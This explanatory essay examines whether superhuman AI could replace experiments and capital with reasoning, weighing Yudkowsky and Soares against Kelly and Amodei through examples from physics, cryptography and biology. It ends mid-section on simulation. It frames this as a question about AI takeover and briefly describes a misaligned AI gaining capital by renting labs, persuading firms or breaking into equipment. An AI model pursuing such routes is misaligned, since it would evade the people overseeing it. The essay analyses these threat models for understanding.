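# Whether superhuman intelligence can substitute for capital and physical experimentation

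## The claim, the objection and what "substitute" means

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers disagree over how much such a system could do in the physical world, and how soon, if it started with only today's data and equipment. Human science and engineering rely on trial and error. Researchers build apparatus, wait for cells to grow or metal to crack, and start again when an idea proves wrong. Some writers expect a superintelligence to skip most of this by inferring or calculating what people have to test. Others expect testing to limit the speed of progress, however intelligent the researcher is.

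If a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could develop decisive technology mostly by thinking, it could take over with little money and little visible activity. If it needed laboratories, factories and years of tests, it would first have to acquire the facilities and run the tests, which would give people time to notice and opportunities to intervene.

### Thinking in place of testing

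Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend a strong version of the view that thought can replace experiment in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that a civilization of minds that thought a thousand times faster than humans would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the ride to twelve minutes, but the whole trip becomes only 2.5 times faster because the hour in the shop remains. No vehicle could make the trip more than three times faster.

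They then argue that the comparison is too gloomy, since thinking trades off against testing. A faster car does nothing to the hour in the shop, whereas more thought can shrink the experimental part of research. Old observations may already contain the answer, and where they don't, a clever researcher may find a quicker test, run many rough tests side by side, or build something that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for data does constrain a superintelligence, but a good deal less than intuition suggests. (Yudkowsky's best-known illustration has a superintelligence considering general relativity after three video frames of a falling apple.)

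Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases where people substituted thought for experiments or money. Photographs of the 1919 solar eclipse confirmed Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, but they say careful thinkers did not need the photographs, because his theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Engineers who build space probes, for whom every experiment costs a fortune, spend far longer getting the design right beforehand than programmers, who can try things all day. The Human Genome Project, planned for fifteen years and $3 billion, finished two years early and $300 million under budget.

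These cases do not all support the same conclusion. Einstein needed few new observations, but the old ones had taken astronomers a long time and many telescopes to collect. The genome researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves attribute this to improved methods and equipment. The researchers' cleverness made their machines more productive, but they still needed the machines. The space probes come closest to the claim, though their designers work with materials and parts that other engineers have been testing for decades.

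### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named and attacked this style of argument in a 2008 blog post, *Thinkism*. He was answering a scenario from the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organization was then called. In that scenario, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, and a few hours later it can design artificial proteins. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such molecules, and two days later it has the parts of a tiny machine that can build better tiny machines. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

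Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking about a problem smartly enough is all it takes to solve it. Kelly's objection has three parts. First, the necessary data may be missing. The existing literature does not explain how a cell ages, so nobody can find the answer by reading and thinking about it. In Kelly's words, "thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data". Second, experiments on living things take days, months or years, and greater intelligence does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Third, some research requires equipment. Kelly writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) repeats these objections and adds that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out.

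Kelly's objection is narrower than the tone of the post suggests. He grants that a superintelligent AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and would ask questions that no human would, but he denies that discoveries would be instant. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim they would be, at least not in general, so both sides could be right if a fifty-year research program took five years.

An early reply to Kelly, *Think Twice* (2013), splits the dispute into two questions: how much data a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than people now run them. On the first question, it cites inventions that seem to have come late. The Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about thirty bronze gears, around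 100 BC, and nobody made anything as intricate for more than 1,400 years. If inventions can go unmade for that long after people have what they need to make them, a better mind might find a great deal in the data humanity has already collected.

This is suggestive but weaker than it looks. It is easy to see afterwards which pieces belonged together, and *Think Twice* admits that nobody knows why complex gearing disappeared for so long; perhaps no society was rich or stable enough to pay for it. In another of its examples, half the people in one study recognized Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, but they already knew what he looked like. A mind can conclude a lot from a little new data when it already has a lot of relevant old data, and Kelly doubts that humanity has the relevant old data about, say, aging.

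### Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

Capital is money and the durable things it buys, such as computers, laboratories, instruments and factories. Economists call two inputs to production substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the pace of the whole process when everything else is abundant, like the hour in the shop. In these terms, Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence is largely a substitute for experiments, and Kelly thinks it is mostly a complement.

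Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures where. A common formula for output Y from experiments and equipment K and intelligence I is

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on K. If ρ is below zero, σ is below 1. In that case, if K stays fixed while I grows without limit, I^ρ approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ)·K. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling.

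But the ceiling can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the formula to AI research with ρ = −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would then make software progress about 30 times faster. (With equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling is 2 to the fifth power, or 32.) So someone can believe that intelligence and experiments are complements and still expect very large acceleration, because the size of the speedup depends on how tight the bottleneck is.

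### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took up the question in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a system he calls "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory work. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

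Amodei rejects two extreme forecasts about the country of geniuses. The first is that it would transform the world in seconds or days, which he thinks leaves out the time needed to build hardware and run biological experiments. The second is that it would add very little, because real-world data or social factors already limit progress. He answers that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could act as well as analyze.

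Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence. A marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of an input when the others stay the same. For example, an air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, another pilot adds almost nothing. For each task, Amodei wants to know how much being smarter helps and over what period, and which other inputs limit output when intelligence is plentiful. He lists five such inputs.

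The first limiting factor is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own rate, and people take time to answer messages. Many experiments must also follow one another because each builds on the last, so a large project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can reduce. The second factor is the need for data. Amodei uses Kelly's example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, "other than perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator", an exception Kelly leaves out. The third factor is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

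The remaining two are constraints from humans and physical laws. Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that already work, and Amodei mentions nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Physics forbids travel faster than light and sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Unlike the other constraints, those from humans would be weaker in an AI takeover. Amodei assumes an AI that does not want to break laws or hurt anyone, and says an unaligned one is a separate discussion. An unaligned AI would still run into people who refuse to cooperate, but respect for the rules on clinical trials would not hold it back.

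Amodei also separates the short run from the long run. A constraint that is fixed this year may loosen later, because the AI can work on it. The AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish instead of live animals, build a bigger accelerator, or help to reform clinical trials. He therefore expects other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, though physical laws will remain a limit. Yudkowsky and Soares make a very similar argument about fast minds working on their own bottlenecks, so much of their disagreement with Amodei is about how long the short run lasts.

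Amodei estimates that powerful AI might deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that these discoveries depend more on ingenuity than on resources. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, and the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing method, had been known for about 25 years before anyone saw what it could do. Amodei could imagine a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10, given enough parallel work, but he is very skeptical of a hundred years in one, because experiments must be done in successive rounds that each take time. He calls all this a guess, and he has no model to support it. The CRISPR example also has the same weakness as the Roman balloon.

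### Minds far above the human level

Some readers think Amodei set the level of intelligence too low. A million fast copies of a Nobel laureate may be a poor guide to something as far above laureates as they are above a chimpanzee. Amodei kept the same reference point in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about AI's dangers, which repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word. The opening post of a forum discussion titled *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* argues that vast differences in intelligence could get around what look to humans like fundamental bottlenecks. Another participant argues that because ability varies so much among people, whose brains all weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts, the point of diminishing returns to intelligence should be a long way off.

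Amodei did consider stronger AI in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which says that powerful AI will probably build more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will become the limits. In a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, quoted in the forum discussion, Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some of these problems than 100 million geniuses. He said that more intelligence keeps helping in chess and Go, but that in biology "at some level, you just have to try things". He added that an AI indifferent to humans could perhaps go off to Mars and build its own automated factories, so some of the slowness he predicts comes from changing a society with its consent.

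The argument from human variation shows at most that minds could be much smarter than ours, not that a much smarter mind would get much more out of each experiment, which is the point at issue. A more direct argument in the forum discussion is that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so one could in principle calculate everything else from them, and experiments beyond those that establish the laws only save computation. Other participants answered that the laws describe how things change but not what is there to begin with. A mind that had never had any information about dogs could not work out what a dog is, however much it computed. The defender of the postcard argument accepted that simulating whole bodies from fundamental physics would be impractical, and kept to the more modest claim that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do, which is much easier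 to defend.

Scott Alexander, on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), describes a comparison used by believers in very powerful AI. A chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident lists of what a superintelligence cannot do. If anything, though, it suggests that intelligence does not replace experiments, since developing helicopters took engines, metalworking and many crashes as well as reasoning.

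### Three strengths of the claim

"Intelligence can replace experiments" can mean that a superintelligence would need no new experiments, that it would need fewer, or that it would run cheaper or faster ones. People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

The no-experiments claim requires either that existing data already settle the question or that the AI can build something that works whatever the answer is. Kelly denies that this is possible for cancer or aging. Yudkowsky and Soares assert it only for some problems, and a single problem of the right kind might be enough for their purposes. The fewer-experiments claim is that an AI could need fewer tests by choosing them well and learning more from each result. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to uncover, but it offers no measurement.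 The cheaper-or-faster claim is that an AI could run the same number of experiments with less money or in less time. Saving time can require more capital, because a laboratory that runs a hundred tests at once instead of one after another needs a hundred sets of equipment.

What the AI is trying to produce also matters. A law of nature is general and compact, and a good theorist can sometimes check it against old records, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit. A working device depends on many particular facts that no general law supplies, such as the impurities in a batch of steel or how a seal ages. Physicists have understood how atomic nuclei fuse in the sun for most of a century, but engineers are still struggling to build a fusion power plant. Relativity is therefore good evidence that great minds can find laws with little new data, but not that they could build a factory that works the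 first time.

Finally, an AI can use capital without owning any. In the scenario Kelly mocked, the AI owns no laboratory and orders from a dozen that other people built, staffed and paid for. It could not proceed without them. An AI could also rent computers, hire contractors, persuade a company to run its tests or break into equipment remotely. None of this makes intelligence a substitute for capital in the economist's sense, since the experiments still use just as much capital. But it could make capital cheap for that AI, as long as the owners keep filling its orders.

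## Learning more from data that already exist

Intelligence can replace an experiment most directly by finding the answer in existing observations. How much it can learn this way depends on the data as well as the reasoner, and probability theory describes the limits fairly exactly.

### How evidence narrows the possibilities

Bayes' rule describes how a reasoner should change its confidence in a hypothesis after seeing data. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data D, one form of the rule is

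P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)].

The left side is the odds of H₁ against H₂ after seeing the data. The right side is the odds before seeing the data, multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under H₁ to its probability under H₂. If the data were twice as likely under H₁ as under H₂, the odds in favor of H₁ double.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can identify one possibility among 2²⁰, or about a million. If one answer has a 99 percent chance, the question yields only about 0.08 bits on average, because the reasoner learns almost nothing from the likely answer. No reasoner, however clever, can expect more than one bit from a yes-or-no answer.

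Reasoners can still differ in how much of the available information they use. Suppose one reasoner can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation, and another only a quarter. To narrow a billion hypotheses to one, the first needs about 30 observations and the second about 72, or 2.4 times as many. The ratio is the same if they start from a trillion. Better inference therefore works like multiplying the data by a factor that depends on how much of the available information people now waste.

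In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that uses all the information in its data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program L bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. As new data arrive, the predictor drops the programs they contradict, adjusts the weights of the rest by Bayes' rule, and combines their weighted predictions of what comes next.

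Suppose the shortest program for the process that really generates the data is K bits long. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−K), so the predictor always gives the actual data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true process gives them. In 1978 Solomonoff used this fact to prove a bound on the predictor's total error:

Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K.

Here Mₜ is the predictor's probability that bit number t will be a 1, μₜ is the true probability, and E is an average over the sequences the process might produce. The sum runs over an endless stream of data but never exceeds a fixed number. For a process that can be described in 10,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 3,470.

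This bound is weaker evidence than it appears that a superintelligence would need little data. An uncompressed color image of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, while the basic equations of physics might fit into a few thousand. But K has to cover everything that shapes the data, including the camera, the lighting, the room and the apple, and these particulars take far more bits to describe than the laws do. Most of the bits in an image also repeat information in neighboring bits. Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor, since no procedure can tell in general which programs will produce an output and which will run forever. A real machine can only approximate it, and the bound does not apply to every approximation.

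### When no reasoner can tell

Solomonoff's bound applies to predicting more of the same data, and a reasoner can do that perfectly without knowing which of two hypotheses is true. If both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the reasoner could observe, the last ratio in Bayes' rule always equals 1 and the odds never change. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available data could not distinguish the hypotheses even in principle. A smarter reasoner may have better grounds for preferring one hypothesis at the start, for example because it is simpler, but the reasoner still cannot use those data to tell which is true.

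In Hendrik Lorentz's theory, motion through an invisible "ether" shrinks objects and slows clocks. Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, had no ether but predicted the same measurements. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's version because it was simpler and led to further discoveries.

More often, two hypotheses make different predictions, but the difference is smaller than the measurement errors. Better instruments or a new kind of experiment could then distinguish them. Kelly's objection about aging amounts to a claim that the existing biological literature has this problem. Nobody can check that claim just by thinking about how intelligent an AI might be.

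### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes an argument about AI through a short story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim one at a time, once a second. Astronomers find that the flickers form a grid of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. Another grid follows every ten years. Physicists work out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and by the fifth grid the new data look almost exactly as they expect. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens who send the message stand for the people who built it.

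Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using observations efficiently. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics. It might guess the theory from a single frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and that data uncorrelated with a fact provide no information about it, but argues that these limits are vastly above human performance. Yudkowsky would even bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to them.

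In a 2023 reply, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal takes the passage to mean that an AI would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list after three frames, and would give general relativity a fairly high probability after one picture of an apple and one of grass. titotal grants that the first few images would teach an AI a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the way its markings shift suggests a solid object in three dimensions, and a third frame can reveal acceleration. But the returns soon diminish, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

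A bigger problem is that the AI could not tell from the video why the apples fall. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but two apples on a webcam drop side by side at the same rate and show no visible attraction to each other. They would do the same if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force, if objects had some unseen property like electric charge, or if the camera were inside an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that a body about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view lies just out of the picture. It also could not learn from the video that gravity weakens with the square of distance, because near the ground, moving one meter higher changes the pull by about three parts in ten million.

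The attraction between the apples themselves is easy to calculate. For two apples of 0.1 kg whose centers are 0.5 m apart,

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal's figure is ten times too small, apparently because it leaves out this division. If the apples floated freely for ten seconds, each would move ½at², or about 1.3 nanometers. For a webcam that shows a one-meter-wide scene across 1,000 pixels, that is roughly a millionth of a pixel. At 30 frames a second, the first three frames span only a fifteenth of a second. In that time each apple would move about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ meters, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

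So the objection holds despite the arithmetic error. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, which is over seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the apples. With enough video, an AI could average out random gusts, but air flowing around two neighboring apples may consistently push them together or apart, and averaging would not remove that error. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts. General relativity is even harder to detect, because its corrections to Newtonian gravity at the earth's surface are roughly one part in a billion.

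### What "consider" could mean

Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would consider general relativity, which takes much less evidence than confirming it. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it, and an AI with plenty of time for mathematics could do the same. General relativity and Newton's theory make almost exactly the same predictions for apples, so an apple that fits one theory fits the other. The ranking of the two theories then depends on which is simpler, and Einstein's equations are short for anyone who knows the mathematics. Their shortness helps less than it seems to, because much of what makes them look natural comes from special relativity and the laws of electromagnetism, which the AI could not get from three frames of an apple.

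Some defenders of the claim say the AI could start from the light in the picture instead of the fall. Shadows, reflections and colored fringes follow the laws of optics, optics leads to electromagnetism, and electromagnetism led Einstein to relativity. An ordinary camera is poorly suited to this because it records only three broad bands of color and discards most of the spectrum. The picture also may not show a real object. After inviting readers to study two sample images, titotal reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contains no theory of gravity, so an AI that inferred general relativity from them would be right about our universe only by accident.

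General relativity could quite possibly be on the AI's list, but that might help very little. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* argues that a brain cannot pick one correct hypothesis out of a million with only 19 bits of evidence, whether by calculation or intuition. By the time Einstein thought of the right equations, he must already have had most of the evidence he needed. This is a good argument about people, who can take only a handful of theories seriously at once. A superintelligence might consider ten billion. If they were equally probable, it would still need about 33 bits of evidence to find the right one.

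An engineer who doesn't know which of two theories is right can sometimes design for both. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of GPS satellites, which engineers programmed with one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. This approach would not work for ten billion candidate theories, because nobody can build a satellite with a clock for each.

titotal admits that no real AI would be as starved of data as the one with the webcam. A real AI would start with most of what humanity has written down, which makes Einstein a better test of the idea than the apple.

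### Einstein and the data already on the shelf

Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* (2008) uses Einstein as an example of how far good reasoning can go with old data. Someone in a closed room cannot tell whether gravity is pulling on the room or the room is accelerating, which is the same ambiguity as in the spaceship objection to the apple. Einstein made it a principle of his new theory that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable because they are fundamentally the same thing. He also required the theory to agree with special relativity and to conserve energy and momentum. After several years of learning the mathematics, he wrote down the simplest equations that met these conditions, and they gave the right orbit for Mercury.

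On this account, Einstein was still reasoning from data, though mostly data about other things. He had learned from the known laws of physics what such laws tend to look like, which narrowed the candidates for the next one. This is probably the best argument for expecting a lot from a superintelligence that has read everything. In working on one problem, it could use whatever people have learned about related problems, which is more than any human expert can read.

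Einstein's evidence had taken a lot of experiment and observation to gather, though. The equations of electromagnetism summed up decades of laboratory work. By 1890 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had used a torsion balance to check that gravity accelerates different materials equally, to about one part in twenty million. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and the pull of the other planets explained all but about 43 arcseconds of that rotation per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers could measure such a small discrepancy only because observers had been timing Mercury's passages across the sun since the seventeenth century.

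Einstein also made mistakes along the way. In 1911 he predicted that starlight grazing the sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. This was roughly half the correct figure of about 1.75, because he had not yet accounted for the curvature of space. Astronomers tried to measure the effect at eclipses in 1912 and 1914, but rain spoiled the first expedition and the outbreak of war spoiled the second. If either had succeeded, its result would have contradicted his prediction.

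Einstein corrected the figure in November 1915 by finishing the theory, without any new observations, though old ones helped. A 1913 version of the theory had yielded only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and he later gave this shortfall as one of his reasons for abandoning it. Mercury therefore helped him reject an earlier version as well as confirm the finished theory, though *Einstein's Speed* mentions only the confirmation. The episode supports Yudkowsky on the main point, since thought and existing data were enough to find the error. But the correction came four years after one of the best physicists in history had published the wrong prediction.

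Gunnar Nordström, another very good physicist, reached a different theory from much the same starting point. The physicist Strassler describes how Nordström developed a theory of gravity that incorporated special relativity, as Einstein was also trying to do. Einstein came to accept that Nordström's theory was mathematically consistent, but it was wrong. It predicted that Mercury's orbit would rotate slightly in the wrong direction and that starlight would not bend. Since at least two theories were mathematically consistent, physicists needed measurements to choose between them, and the measurements of Mercury already existed.

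*Einstein's Speed* itself warns against reading too much into such stories. People remember whoever reached the truth first, and that tends to be someone who guessed correctly from very little evidence. Those who reasoned just as boldly but guessed wrong are mostly forgotten, so this kind of reasoning looks more reliable than it is.

*If Anyone Builds It* also gets the dates wrong when it says that eight years passed before anyone tested general relativity on new data. The theory was published in 1915, according to Horgan's *Einstein and Science's Assault on Common Sense*, and the eclipse took place on 29 May 1919, so the wait was about three and a half years. Eight years is the time from 1911, when Einstein published a figure that was half the right size, to the eclipse. An eager civilization that tested the 1911 prediction at once would have found evidence against it.

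### A 29-year-old puzzle solved from published numbers

Relativity is a century old, and the history of its discovery can always be reinterpreted. In a clearer example from October 2026, an AI found an answer in information that had long been public.

Web browsers and many other programs use elliptic curves, a type of equation, to create and check digital signatures. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of recommended curves. Each came with a "seed", a 160-bit number that is scrambled by a function called a hash to produce part of the curve's equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and some people suspected it had picked them to produce curves with a secret weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee,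 Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and had then forgotten the wording.

The story was false. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator, which someone had started from a computer's clock time. The program took the generator's output 20 bytes at a time and tried each piece as a seed until it found an acceptable curve. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, comes from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had announced a reward for the answer in 2023, verified the claim by rewriting the procedure independently.

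An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's AI, Claude. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude solved it in less than 30 minutes. The employee did not mention the passphrase story, which may have helped, because human searchers had spent their effort trying to reconstruct a sentence that never existed.

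The puzzle was close to ideal for pure inference. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even trying 10,000 pieces of output for every second gives only about 2³⁹ candidates, compared with 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. The chance that any candidate would match a given published seed by accident is about one in 2¹²¹, so a single match settles the question, and anyone with a computer can check it. Very few questions in biology or engineering have answers that can be confirmed so conclusively and easily.

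The procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing. Valsorda and others considered several explanations, including a bug in the 1997 software and a generator that skipped some of its output, but none fitted well. The published numbers may not contain the answer. A copy of the original program would probably settle the question, but greater intelligence can't guarantee that one survives.

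### Mathematics

Mathematics is a more extreme case, because a proof requires no observations. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a report based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, explains that an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer check every step. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems that they had kept unpublished so that no AI could have seen them in training. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six within the week allowed. Later that year, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers could check.

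These results are better evidence than the late inventions in *Think Twice* that people miss important conclusions, because here all the premises had been available for generations. Biologists may well have overlooked something too in a million papers, which is more than any of them could read.

But mathematics is also an unusually favorable case. Its axioms, the assumptions from which proofs start, settle most of the questions that mathematicians ask. (There are exceptions, such as the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute.) A failed attempt uses only computing time, and a successful one can be recognized with near certainty. Calculating the consequences of known physical laws shares some of these advantages, but a biologist with a clever idea about a cell usually has none of them.

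### Hypotheses from the biological literature

Two biological cases test what an AI can learn from published research. Both involve Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system in which several AI agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The top one matched the team's own explanation, that the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Google DeepMind says this result was unpublished and known only inside the laboratory. Penadés wondered whether someone had got into his computer, and Google assured him the system had not seen his files.

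The final step was unpublished, but much of the work leading to it was not. In 2023 Penadés's team published a paper showing that pieces of DNA from this family take tails from viruses in order to spread, and *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the researchers had given Co-Scientist this paper. The system still had to infer that tails from different viruses would let the DNA reach different species. That inference was useful, since the team had taken a long time to think of it, but it was a much shorter step than "unpublished" suggests because the earlier work had already supplied most of the bits of information.

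Co-Scientist ranked the right explanation first in a list of five. Penadés was so impressed because he already knew the answer from experiments. A laboratory that started with the list alone would have had good reason to test the top entry first, but not to skip the test. It would have saved the years spent looking for the hypothesis, and perhaps some experiments on worse ones.

The second case is a better test because nobody knew the answer beforehand. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two candidates based on the literature and his long experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis and promoted the regeneration of liver cells.

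The result is encouraging about the AI's judgment, but five drugs are far too few to prove that it beats an expert's. If exactly two of the five worked and it made no difference who proposed them, there would be a 30 percent chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three. It still took cell tests to learn which drugs worked; Peltz could not tell from the literature that his own two would fail. Finding out whether a drug that works in a dish will help a patient requires further trials.

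Both cases come from the company that makes the system, which had an incentive to choose flattering ones. They support the claim that an AI can reduce the number of experiments by finding good hypotheses in what people already know, but both required experiments. Google DeepMind itself describes its agents as "conjecture machines" whose ideas people still have to test in the physical world, which is slow and costly.

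### Where the data are missing

By contrast, particle physics, the example both Kelly and Amodei chose, has a theory that agrees with almost everything that happens in colliders. Physicists know that this theory, the Standard Model, is incomplete because it does not include gravity. Strassler mentions M-theory as one candidate for a deeper theory. It is mathematically consistent and includes quantum gravity, but it is so difficult to test that nobody knows whether it describes nature.

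Theories of quantum gravity would differ most clearly in their predictions at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the largest collider. At the energies it can reach, many of these theories may predict practically the same collisions. String theorists often estimate that their theory allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ different versions of physics. Identifying one of them takes only about 1,660 bits, less than a page of text. The collider has recorded vastly more data than that, but if the versions predict the same results at its energies, almost none of those data help identify the right one.

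A superintelligence might find an anomaly that physicists missed in old data, show that most of the candidate theories are inconsistent, or notice a pattern in the known laws, as Einstein did. Any of these could be a great discovery, and nobody can rule them out. But if several consistent theories remained, and their predictions differed only at energies nobody had reached, the AI would have to find somewhere else in nature where the predictions differ, or build a machine to test them.

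## Using simulation in place of physical tests

Chemists and engineers mostly know the laws they need, unlike particle physicists, who are still looking for one. In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that their equations were too complicated to solve. If so, mixing two chemicals to see what happens is a way of getting the answer to a calculation, and a mind with a good enough computer could get the same answer without the chemicals. This idea underlies the postcard argument and is the best reason to hope that simulation could replace physical tests. How far that hope is justified depends on how much computation the tests save.

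### The price of an exact answer

The equation Dirac had in mind is Schrödinger's:

Ĥψ(r₁, …, r_N) = Eψ(r₁, …, r_N).

The wavefunction ψ gives a number for every possible arrangement of all N electrons, and E is their energy. Ĥ stands for operations that account for the electrons' motion, their attraction to the atomic nuclei and the repulsion between every pair of electrons. The repulsion makes the equation hard to solve because each electron's behavior depends on where all the others are, so nobody can solve for the electrons one at a time.

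titotal works out the cost for table salt. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. With ten grid points along each dimension of space, each electron has 10³ possible positions, and the 28 together have (10³)²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ arrangements. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so there is nowhere to write the wavefunction down, let alone calculate it.

Electrons are interchangeable, so a program needs to store only one of any set of arrangements that differ only by swapping electrons, which cuts the table from 10⁸⁴ numbers to roughly 10⁶². Avoiding the table altogether saves far more. Coupled cluster, the method chemists trust most for small molecules, starts from a simple guess and adds corrections for small groups of electrons. The computing time for its standard version grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as big takes 128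 times as long, but this growth is still far slower than exponential. The figure of 10⁸⁴ therefore rules out only one way of doing the calculation, and the usefulness of the faster methods depends on how much accuracy they lose.

### Band gaps

titotal's test case is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the color of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV), and silicon's is about 1.1 eV. titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any given crystal to within 1 percent.

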